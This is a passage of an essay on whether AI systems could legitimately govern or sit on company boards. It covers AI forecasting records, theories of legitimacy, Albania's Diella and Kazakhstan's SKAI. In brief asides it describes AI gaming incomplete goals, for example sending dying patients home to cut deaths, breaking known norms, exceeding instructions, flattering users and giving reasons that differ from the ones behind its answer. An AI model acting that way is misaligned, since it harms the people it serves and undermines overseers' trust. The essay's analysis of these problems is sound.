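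The blogger Dynomight has listed several remedies, one of which is to make some decisions at random, so that the choice reveals nothing about the circumstances. Few regions would be willing to decide on a hospital at random. FutureSearch asks its system to imagine advising someone who is about to decide. It says that this works when there is one decider, who supplies the context, will decide soon and cannot easily reverse the decision. A charity making a grant usually meets these conditions. A council's decision to build a hospital is hard to reverse, but the council has many members and may take a year to decide. FutureSearch supports its method by noting that the system's reasoning looks like that of a good human adviser, which is weaker evidence than a record of correct predictions.

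### Planning with a computer

Economists argued about whether planners could calculate the best policy long before AI could make forecasts. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If the state owned all the land and factories, he reasoned, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices. Without prices, planners could not tell which of two ways of building a railway wasted less. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices themselves, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. His 1967 essay *The Computer and the Market* said that a computer could now solve the necessary equations in less than a second. He described the market as a calculating device from before the electronic age, though he admitted that some problems would be too large for any computer.

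Computers have since become far more powerful, which answers much of the worry about calculation. Hayek's separate objection was that knowledge is scattered, so planners would lack the right data. AI has weakened this objection too, at least for knowledge that someone has written down, because it can follow more sources than any ministry could assign staff to. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes an AI system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one forecast and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

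However, a nurse may know which patients will stop coming if the bus route changes, but never have written it down. Hayek later described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise learn, such as whether people will pay for a new kind of clinic. More computing power does not reveal such facts, though a machine could run trials to find them. People also have reasons to mislead a planner. A hospital manager who expects cuts will exaggerate how many beds the hospital needs, whereas someone who has to pay for the beds has a reason to be honest.

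Companies such as Walmart already plan on an enormous scale, as supporters of planning point out. But they use prices set by outside markets, and they go bankrupt if they plan badly enough.

So computing power removes part of the knowledge problem. The remaining part is a reason to prefer markets to central planners, but not a reason to prefer human planners to machines, since a hospital board does not know what each of its nurses knows either. Sætra suggests that wide participation would bring some of this scattered knowledge into an AI technocracy. A market also would not give everyone an acceptable way to compare lives with journeys, because it gives more weight to people with more money.

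### How well machines forecast

AI forecasting improved quickly between 2025 and 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of the best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won clearly, by an average of 20 points per question on the platform's scale. In early 2026, they won by 1.25 points over 99 questions, which could easily have been chance. Nine of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every AI system.

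In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute acknowledged that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimated how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. It also points out that an earlier model's forecasts almost exactly matched the market prices it was shown, so newer systems may be partly copying market prices too. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but these criticisms are fair. The post's other claim, that Metaculus's professionals beat AI "by a large margin", no longer fits the 2026 results.

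An AI then won the seasonal Metaculus Cup on 5 September, against hundreds of entrants. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Even if AI forecasts were only about as accurate as human ones, a council could afford far more of them. Governments have started to buy AI forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, another forecasting company,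 has worked for the British government.

Forecasters in these contests mostly predict what will happen, and anyone can check their answers later. A government also needs to know what difference its policy would make, and nobody can observe the same region both with and without a central hospital. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier on questions like "if this happens, how likely is that?", it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think AI has improved since then but is still worse than top superforecasters. They are now testing it on a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

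Experiments offer a more direct test because they compare people who received a treatment with similar people who did not. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to predict the results. She used only studies whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is less than one point. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a typical error of 0.082 standard deviations. The models also estimated their own uncertainty well. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained between 75% and 83%.

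This is the best evidence so far that machines can forecast the effects of policies, but it comes from favourable cases. Vivalt needed studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to predict. Many of the effects were small, so a forecast of no effect was often nearly right, although Astra's average squared error was about half that of always forecasting no effect. A few papers accounted for much of the error, and a government would particularly want to know about surprises like those. An experiment also usually changes things for some people while everyone around them carries on as before, but a policy can have wider effects. If a region closes two hospitals, for example, doctors may move away, house prices may change and a private clinic may open.

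When Vivalt considers how a government might use the forecasts to pick the most effective policies, she treats equal changes in every outcome as equally valuable and leaves out costs. A real government would have to include costs and decide how much each outcome matters, which brings back the value judgement in the formula.

Models can also fail on policies that researchers have already studied. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested four models on 40 published policy evaluations, most of which were probably in their training data. On questions about whether a policy had raised, lowered or not affected something, the models were right 69% of the time, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, was right 94% of the time. One of the hardest cases was a famous study in which more parents collected their children late after daycare centres began fining them for it. Overall, the models did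 about as well on surprising results like this as on unsurprising ones, although the paper emphasises the surprising ones.

In the same paper, accuracy fell from 72% to 34% when a question mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had had no effect. An official might therefore get the forecast they wanted by choosing how to describe the problem. A council could guard against this by having its opponents write a second description and comparing the two forecasts.

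Nobody knows how good AI is at forecasting over decades, because competent systems have not existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years. The past can also be a poor guide when something new is happening. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. A hospital built now will probably still be in use in 2070, so its planners have to guess what medicine will be like by then.

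### Goals that leave gaps

The hospital example has assumed that people can tell the machine everything they care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this task to writing a contract, in which a principal, such as an employer, writes down what an agent should do on its behalf. Ideally the contract would cover every possible situation, and *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) describes such a "complete contingent contract" as the ideal for AI too. But real contracts are nearly always incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything or describe it precisely enough. The goals that people give an AI system are incomplete in the same way.

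Incomplete goals cause trouble when the agent is good at pursuing them. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of patients who had heart bypass surgery. Economists later found that surgeons and hospitals had responded partly by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse as a result. An AI system told to reduce deaths in hospital could also favour healthier patients, or send dying patients home. To prevent this, the region would have to anticipate each of these responses and add a rule against it.

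People can work with incomplete contracts because norms outside the contract fill the gaps. A builder knows that he should keep the neighbours' children away from an open trench even if his contract does not say so, and a court would probably agree. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers try to build AI that can use these norms to fill gaps in its goals, as people do. On this view, people do not have to specify every goal in advance, because the AI can learn the unwritten ones.

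Language models have made this reply much stronger than it was in 2018. A current chatbot would probably object to a plan to send dying patients home. But an AI that knows a norm may still break it when the norm conflicts with its goal, and AI systems do sometimes exceed their instructions. Norms also change, can conflict, and may give little guidance on new questions, such as whether a hospital should let patients choose an AI surgeon with a better record over a human one. When people disagree about how to fill a gap in a contract, they can go to court, and the losing side normally accepts the ruling because the court had the authority to make it.

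Economists who study contracts, notably Oliver Hart, emphasise the right to decide whatever a contract leaves out, which can matter more than the written terms. If people set the goals and a machine chose the means, a region could keep this right by requiring the machine to refer back to the council anything the goals didn't cover. The machine would have to recognise these gaps, and there would be many. The council would again be making thousands of decisions if the machine referred them all, but a machine that filled most of them itself would hold much of the power to govern, even though people had set all its goals.

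## The right to govern and who answers for decisions

Suppose the region lets a machine fill the gaps in its health care goals, and as a result fewer patients die and waiting times fall over ten years. The machine then orders a village clinic to close, and the villagers ask what gives it the right. Its record is a reason to think the closure is a good decision, but the villagers could accept that and still ask why the machine is entitled to make it.

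Whether a good record can give AI the right to govern depends on what makes rule legitimate. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), describes three kinds of theory. Instrumentalists judge a procedure by its results alone, so for them the machine with the best record has the best claim to govern. Proceduralists want a procedure to have certain qualities whatever it produces, such as letting the people it affects understand it and contribute. Danaher prefers the third kind, which considers both results and procedure. If only results mattered, an inquiry could mistreat witnesses whenever this made its findings more accurate. A theory based only on procedure would let an inquiry reach a disastrous decision without losing any legitimacy, as long as it treated everyone with respect.

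### Knowing best and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund is the best-known critic of the idea that those who know best should rule, a system he calls epistocracy. Danaher sets out the argument for it like this:

- Some outcomes are better than others, and we should judge public decision-making by whether it reaches the better ones.
- In any society, some people know more than others about how to reach them.
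- If so, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
- Therefore, it is more likely to be legitimate when authority belongs to an elite who know best.

Many democrats argue against rule by experts by denying that political questions have correct answers, or that only a few people know them. According to *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of his work, Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and instead disputes the inference that knowing the answers gives someone the right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to control his diet.

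Estlund thinks a justification for political power has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he applies this to the economist Bryan Caplan's suggestion that economists should have more votes. Even if economists know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, so their expertise cannot justify the extra votes to everyone.

The region's machine would be harder to doubt than an economist, because anyone could compare ten years of its forecasts with what happened. But a good record would remove only some of the doubts Estlund has in mind, because the machine's plan for the clinic also rests on a value judgement about lives and journeys that a villager could reasonably reject.

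In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best", when true, seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy is right. This objection is serious because some apparently reasonable people doubt majority rule too, and Estlund has to explain why their doubts do not count against it.

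Jason Brennan, another defender of epistocracy, argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that citizens have a right that the people who hold power over them be competent and use that power competently. He would therefore usually restrict voting to people who know enough about politics. In a reply to Estlund quoted in the blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he says that someone commits the expert/boss fallacy only by treating expertise as enough to justify power. Brennan needs only the weaker claim that incompetence is a reason to deny people power.

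That claim could justify removing an ignorant or corrupt government, but it does not establish which competent replacement should take over. If the region's elected health board is already competent, the villagers have what Brennan says they are owed. A machine that would do better gains no right to replace the board, just as a better surgeon may not take over an operation from a competent one.

Other objections to epistocracy concern how citizens stand towards one another. A villager who loses a vote may win the next one, but under epistocracy, Estlund says, some people are "formally and permanently subjected to the rule of certain others" (quoted in Landa and Pevnick, 2019). Landa and Pevnick reply that this may be a good defence of direct democracy but not of representative democracy, where elected legislators also have powers that other citizens lack. However, a villager can vote against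 legislators and stand for election herself, whereas she could never hold the machine's office.

A supporter of machine rule could answer, like Sætra, that it would at least exclude everyone equally from governing. But this equality would hold only if no person controlled the machine. Even then, people can be equal without governing themselves, as the subjects of a distant emperor may be.

### Danaher's argument from opacity

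Danaher is not worried about machines seizing power. He is worried that governments will adopt algorithms for good reasons, such as speed and accuracy, and end up with decisions that people can no longer follow. He argues as follows:

- Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
- Increasing reliance on algorithms leaves people less able to do either.
- Therefore, reliance on algorithms is a threat to legitimate decision-making.

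He argues that citizens must be able to understand how decisions are made because they are moral equals. If a tax office uses a program to choose whom to audit, people must be able to examine and dispute the factors the program uses, not just be told that it picks likely tax evaders. They don't need to understand every detail.

Danaher uses Amazon warehouses to show how people lose the ability to follow a system. An algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. Everyone can understand that the aim is to save space and time, but no worker could keep track of where everything is, so they depend on the algorithm to guide them round the shelves.

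Danaher thinks public decision-making could go the same way, and that this would be hard to prevent. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret. Systems that learn from data form their own rules, which even their programmers may be unable to explain. Programs also work on top of other programs, so someone who understood one might still not understand the result.

Danaher did not conclude that governments should get rid of algorithms, which can find tax evaders an understaffed agency would miss and, if carefully designed, might be less biased against minorities than officials are. He looked for ways to keep these benefits without losing people's understanding of decisions, but doubted that any of them would be enough by itself. One is to give everyone an AI assistant that explains the other systems. Danaher objected that most people could not build such an assistant and would have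 to rely on those who could. Chatbots have since made assistants cheap and widely available, but most people still rely on others to build them. A villager who asks a chatbot why the clinic is closing is trusting a system controlled by a company to explain what another system decided.

Reuben Binns argues in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that Danaher's problem may be smaller than it looks. Many public systems use fairly simple models, such as decision trees, which reach a result through a series of questions a person can follow. Researchers are also developing ways to explain particular outputs of complex models. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes opacity caused by complexity from opacity caused by companies withholding their data, models and instructions as trade secrets. A government could remove much of the secrecy by refusing to buy any system it may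 not open to inspection. Complexity is harder to remove, and simpler models may be less accurate. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, accepts that Danaher's threat has troubling implications for social justice but argues that governments still seem to have good reasons to use algorithms.

Requiring understanding may also be too strict. An English jury gives no reasons for its verdict, and the law generally forbids jurors to reveal how they reached it, yet most people consider the verdict legitimate. This may be because jurors are ordinary citizens selected at random, and because a convicted defendant can seek to appeal. If so, participation and a chance to appeal can partly make up for missing reasons. The villagers would have neither unless someone designed the system to allow for both.

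Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher oversimplifies. According to Volkov, opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. For example, officials who hide their reasons for closing the clinic may deprive the villagers of a fair chance to object. But algorithms do not seem to have obligations of this kind. Volkov concludes that standards developed for human rulers do not apply to algorithms with quite the same force, and that critics of algocracy need new arguments.

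This does not make rule by algorithm legitimate. A flood that destroys the clinic violates nobody's rights, but it has no right to be obeyed either. In practice, people choose, build and run the systems that governments use. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that both public agencies and private firms should count as agents of the public when they make decisions that affect people's rights. They choose the criteria and decide how to handle errors, while the public usually sees only the result. If this is right, the duties that Volkov cannot find in the algorithm belong to the people who choose, build and run it, and his doubt applies fully only to a machine with no such people. If that machine governed the villagers, their ruler would owe them nothing, which seems a good reason to reject it.

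### Using power properly and having a right to it

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that anyone who governs must use power for justified ends, use it in the right way and have a right to use it. He calls the last two standards "procedural legitimacy" and "proper authority", although other writers use "legitimacy" for both. The region's machine might serve justified ends perfectly and still fail the other two.

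For Lazar, using power properly means using no more of it than the task needs and following clear rules that people know in advance. Those who govern must treat like cases alike, and anyone they decide against must be able to see the evidence and reply to it. The people must also be able to challenge those in power and eventually replace them.

Lazar argues that competence does not give a ruler the right to rule, even when combined with good procedure. He argues that those who govern need democratic authorisation because it gives the people they govern control over them, and so restores some equality between the two groups.

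His example of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, shows why it matters who holds power. Previously, people could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once only through legislation or the courts. The head of the company that owns COMPAS could do it by telling the engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Even if the new definition were better, nobody had authorised the company to choose it.

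Lazar also argues that people must be able to find out whether those who govern them meet these standards. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables. The town notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter she did not drop, but he has no way to prove that he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority, since authority depends partly on people being able to know about it.

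He therefore argues that those who govern owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, so they need not explain every decision as long as they can do so when asked. Often they can explain how the whole system works instead. The explanation must let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether the system has proper authority and follows proper procedure. The region could perhaps meet this standard with a model whose calculations nobody fully understood, if residents could find out who set its aims, whether it treated like cases alike and how to challenge it.

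The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on disagreement and resistance among its officials, as well as written rules, to limit power. The American founders divided power between institutions and assumed that people, who can disagree and resist, would run them. A machine that carried out every order immediately would remove this resistance even if it broke no written rule. Its designers could teach it to refuse some orders, but it would then have a veto over elected governments, and someone would have to authorise that too.

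### What the public accepts

The public may accept an illegitimate government, perhaps because of propaganda, or reject a legitimate one. But if a government's right to govern depends on the public authorising it, public opinion matters. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) objects that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without drawing on the political philosophy about it.

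Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested these opinions with an experiment in April 2019. They recruited 572 people from a German panel of unpaid volunteers and gave each person one of three short texts about how the European Union sets its annual budget. In one version, politicians decided, as they do now. In another, an AI system decided alone, and in the third, an AI system made suggestions that politicians then passed. The researchers told participants that the versions with AI were hypothetical. The budget was the same in all three.

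Participants then answered questions on a five-point scale. The table compares the two versions with AI to politicians deciding alone. The effect size r runs from 0 to 1 here, and researchers usually call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium.

| What participants judged | AI alone | AI suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens had a say | 0.49 lower (r = 0.25) | 0.26 lower (r = 0.13) |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate | 0.35 lower (r = 0.15) | No clear difference |
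| Whether the budget would achieve its goals | 0.22 lower (r = 0.11) | No clear difference |
| Whether they accepted the decision | 0.35 lower (r = 0.15) | No clear difference |

Participants rated AI alone below politicians on every measure. When politicians kept the final decision, using AI did not clearly lower participants' opinion of the process or the result, but they still felt that citizens had less of a say. Even under the existing arrangement, they rated citizens' say at only 1.9 out of 5. Since the budget was the same in every case, the lower ratings for AI must have come from how it was supposed to have made the decision.

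The effects are small, and the sample did not represent Germany, let alone Europe. About 59% of participants had a university-level education. No AI had ever set such a budget, so participants had no record to judge it by. An AI with ten years of good results might be rated more highly, but perhaps not on whether citizens had a say, because good results do not give them one.

Opinion polls suggest that a substantial minority would go further. In a 2019 survey that Starke and Lünich cite, 25% of Europeans were "somewhat or totally in favor" of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In a 2021 survey by the same research centre, at IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported reducing the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an algorithm. The higher figure may partly reflect the wording, since people who dislike politicians could welcome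 having fewer of them, and an algorithm with some of the seats would still need human votes to pass anything. Both polls predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to opinion in 2026.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania appeared to go further than any other country in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. He said it would gradually take over decisions about public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, and make them completely free of corruption. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website.

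The state's information technology agency developed Diella. In December 2025 the authorities put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest while investigating whether they had rigged tenders. The suspicions concerned the agency's own contracts, not Diella's work, but they suggest a weakness in Rama's promise. Software cannot take bribes, but a company could bribe the people who write the conditions of a tender, supply the data or maintain the system.

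Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party went to the Constitutional Court to challenge parts of two presidential decrees from September 2025 that made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor the law provides for. The court dismissed the case on 8 October 2026 and published its decision on 9 November.

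It did so on procedural grounds, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), a report on the published decision. The members had used a procedure for reviewing general rules, but the court found that these parts of the decrees concerned one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rule. The court also considered whether the case was a dispute about which institution holds which powers, but the members could not bring such a dispute because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. The court therefore did not rule on the substance of their complaint.

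The court nevertheless found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet or an official of any kind. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), a report based on the state news agency's account, quotes the court's description of Diella as a program that is not a real person and cannot act independently. The rules about who may become a minister therefore do not apply to it. The court described Diella's job as processing data on tenders faster and more efficiently, which is much less than Rama had promised.

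The court added that public powers come from the constitution and the law, and that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace them. An official who is given a power by law remains responsible for whatever they do through AI. Radio Nacional (2026) reports that the court also wanted public uses of AI to have a clear legal basis and human oversight, and wanted institutions to be able to suspend a system if someone might have tampered with its data.

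One judge supported the dismissal but thought the court should have stopped once it found that the decrees contained no general rule, because the members had not asked it to consider anything else. Two others, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They would have ruled on the substance and struck down the provisions, because a minister has to be a real person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They did not accept that presenting Diella as a minister was merely a political choice or a matter of image.

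The majority and the dissenters seem to agree that a program cannot be a minister under Albania's constitution, but they differ on whether calling it one was unlawful. Under the majority's reading, Diella is software that the prime minister is responsible for, so Albania has not tested whether a machine can hold public power. If Diella helps the wrong company win a contract, Albanians can blame Rama and vote against his party. But the title of minister may make it harder for them to see that he is responsible, which supports the dissenters' view that the title was more than a matter of image.

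### Changing the law by consent

The Albanian court was interpreting the present constitution, which Albanians can amend. The villagers' region could likewise hold a referendum on giving its machine power over health care, if national law allowed it. A majority would then bind a minority, as happens with most constitutional changes. If the right to govern comes from authorisation, it seems a machine could acquire that right through a fair vote.

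Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. He argues that both should be informed and public, and that people must be able to withdraw them. Each of these conditions would be hard for a machine to meet.

Voters would need to know what the system is designed to achieve, how it weighs lives against journeys, who can change it and how often it has been wrong. If Albanians had voted for Diella because of Rama's promise, they would have approved something very different from the tool the court described.

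The villagers would also need to know which system they had authorised. AI companies replace their models often, and a new version may weigh things differently even if it has the same name. A villager given an order would have no way of knowing whether it came from the authorised system. The law would have to identify the system publicly and specify which changes need a new vote.

Withdrawing consent would probably be the hardest part. A region might keep the legal right to dismiss the machine but lose the ability to manage without it, for example because its planners had retired and nobody else understood the hospital schedules. To have a real choice, the region would have to keep paying and training people to do the machine's work. It could also make the machine's authority expire every few years unless voters renewed it. Since AI can be very persuasive, the machine should have no part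 in informing voters about the renewal.

A vote to give up the power to withdraw would differ from other irreversible choices to which people can validly consent, such as donating a kidney. A donor knows roughly what she is agreeing to, and the operation is soon over. A machine that governed permanently would keep making decisions about matters that nobody had thought of at the time of the vote, and for people who had not yet been born. Those people would be in the permanent subjection that Estlund objects to, and their grandparents' consent seems a poor reason for them to accept it.

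The villagers would also need someone to answer for the machine's decisions. If the referendum gave the machine full power over health care, no official would hold that power, so nobody would lose office for wrongly closing the clinic. The region could avoid this by giving the power to an elected health board that could delegate it to the machine. The board would then have to answer to the villagers for the closure, and they could vote it out or make it take the decision back.

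## AI as a company director or chief executive

A company works rather like the villagers' health board. Shareholders elect directors, who delegate most decisions to a chief executive and can take them back. Giving some of these jobs to an AI looks easier than letting it govern a region, partly because a company has a narrower goal, usually to make money for its owners. Owners who dislike the AI's decisions can sell their shares, whereas a villager would have to move house. Competition also limits the damage, since a company whose AI decides badly will lose customers to its rivals.

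"Maximise the value of the shares" is a much clearer instruction than "serve the city", and share prices can even settle some disagreements that would divide a council. Suppose a furniture maker could either close its older factory and pay out the savings now, or modernise it and earn more in ten years. A retired shareholder may want money now, while a younger one may be happy to wait. In a well-functioning market, both should still favour whichever plan makes the shares worth more today, because the retired shareholder can sell some of her shares at the higher price.

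But shareholders can want things besides profit. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that many would give up some profit to avoid, for example, pollution, so a company that serves its owners should not always maximise its market value. An AI running the company would then have to weigh one owner's wants against another's, as it would with residents if it ran a city.

The factory's workers can resign, but if the factory is the town's main employer, they can't replace their jobs as easily as an investor replaces shares. Countries disagree about how much say workers should have in how companies are run. In large German companies, employees elect up to half of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers, while in most American companies shareholders elect the whole board. Someone has to decide whose interests a company's AI should serve before it has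 a goal to maximise.

Even a company that cares only about profit leaves gaps in the goals it gives an AI, just as people leave gaps in contracts. A furniture maker, for example, may never have told its AI whether to drop a small supplier that depends on the company, or how much risk of bankruptcy to accept for a chance of doubling its profits.

### What directors must do themselves

About two-thirds of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(b) of the state's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, so neither a program nor another company can be a director.

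Directors may delegate a great deal, however. Under section 141(a), a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors can leave daily decisions to officers and employees. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, explains that Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or outside experts, as long as they reasonably believe an outside expert is competent and the company chose that expert with care. But directors may not give up their authority altogether, and they must supervise whatever they delegate.

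Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and act as a reasonably prudent person would, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company and its shareholders before their own interests. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors have taken proper care, and they rarely punish an honest decision that turned out badly. In 1985, however, Delaware's Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without properly finding out what the company was worth. An AI director could avoid that failing by reading every relevant document before the vote.

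Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, but its section on officers does not repeat that rule. A listed company would still need a human chief executive, because federal law requires the chief executive to certify its financial reports personally. Anyone who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

It is less clear how the law should treat directors who follow an AI's advice. Langenbucher considers treating AI as a technical tool, like a spreadsheet, or as an expert, and finds that neither comparison fits. She imagines a board that asks an AI what price investors will pay when the company first sells shares to the public. The AI finds patterns in past sales, which might involve the chief executive's looks or the hours of sunshine. German courts require directors to check that an expert's advice is plausible. A director could ask a human expert why such things should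 matter and judge the answer, but might have no way to check the advice of an AI whose workings nobody can follow.

This contrast is weaker with today's chatbots, which will discuss their advice for as long as a director likes. Still, the reasons a chatbot gives may not be the ones that produced its answer, so a director can find them convincing and miss a mistake in the answer. Langenbucher also asks whether directors still own a decision if they appoint the candidate an AI suggests, despite their unease, because they believe the AI judges people better than they do. Legally, the decision is theirs, but it is hard to say what their judgement added to it.

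### The case for changing the law

In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Daeenabi (2025) argues that American law should let companies appoint AI systems as directors, as well as people and organisations. He thinks the usual justifications for requiring directors to be natural persons fail, and that the requirement is hard to reconcile with freedom of contract. This is a good argument about shareholders, who choose to invest and could avoid companies with AI directors, but it is weaker for a company's workers, who may have taken their jobs long before it appointed one.

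Kelley (2026), in *Codifying Command*, also wants AI to vote alongside human directors, and examines ways to give it more power under existing law. A company might grant it a power of attorney, let it act through a legal entity, or amend its bylaws to delegate decisions to it. But Delaware courts do not let directors vote by proxy, so a director could not authorise an AI to cast her vote. A bylaw alone probably could not remove the board's authority over the company either. Kelley accepts that, for now, the law confines AI on boards to roles without a vote.

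One argument for AI directors is that they might be more independent than people. Companies appoint independent directors to oversee management, but managers usually have a say in choosing them and often move in the same social circles. Resnick's *The Independence Illusion* gives the example of the payments company Block, whose board approved a $300 million purchase of Tidal, a struggling music service. Tidal belonged to the musician Jay-Z, a friend of Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey. A Delaware court called the deal "a terrible business decision" but dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit, because friendship alone does not disqualify a director. Resnick discusses a proposal by Zhaoyi Li to appoint AI systems as independent directors, since they have no friends to please or careers to protect.

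An AI may have its designers' biases, but Resnick replies that people can correct a program after testing it, which they cannot do with a friendship. This helps only if the right people make the corrections. If management chooses the AI, writes its instructions and can replace it with a more agreeable one, the AI could be less independent than Dorsey's board. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which would be a serious fault in a director whose job is to object. Shareholders could reduce the problem by choosing the system themselves and barring managers from changing it.

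A popular AI model could sit on the boards of dozens of competing companies. Since 1914, American antitrust law has restricted people from serving as directors of competitors, partly because they could help the companies fix prices. Even if the copies of the model shared no information, they might all make the same mistake at once.

### SKAI's seat in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, gave an AI a seat on its board without waiting for a change in the law. The fund holds many of the country's largest state companies and has $96 billion in assets (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board. Kazakh citizens cannot sell their stake in the fund, so it lacks one of the features that make companies look like an easier case.

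SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, joined the board of the fund Samruk-Kazyna on 26 September 2025, and the fund announced the appointment on 2 October. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" that has voting rights and analyses the fund's rules and the board's decisions since 2008. It uses a Kazakh language model and runs on the fund's own servers, without access to the open internet. At its first meeting, on 17 October, the board discussed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

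By January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six meetings. Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, said in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* that each meeting covers three to seven items, and that SKAI gives an opinion on each and votes accordingly. He said SKAI had voted in favour of almost everything, as had the other directors.

QAMS, an association of Kazakh minority shareholders, asked the country's financial regulator whether the appointment was legal. The regulator replied that article 54 of the law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person to be a director of any such company, including state-owned ones. It added that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal responsibility. The association published the reply in January 2026, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем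 АО* ("Kazakhstan finds the appointment of an AI as a company manager illegal"). The association also asked the prosecutor general to assess the decision.

The fund kept SKAI on the board anyway. When a new human director joined in April, the stock exchange KASE's notice *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) listed the board's size as "eight people", a total that includes SKAI. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of a report the fund published on 30 June 2026, also lists SKAI among the board's eight members. But it counts only four independent directors, all human, so the fund no longer seems to treat SKAI as independent.

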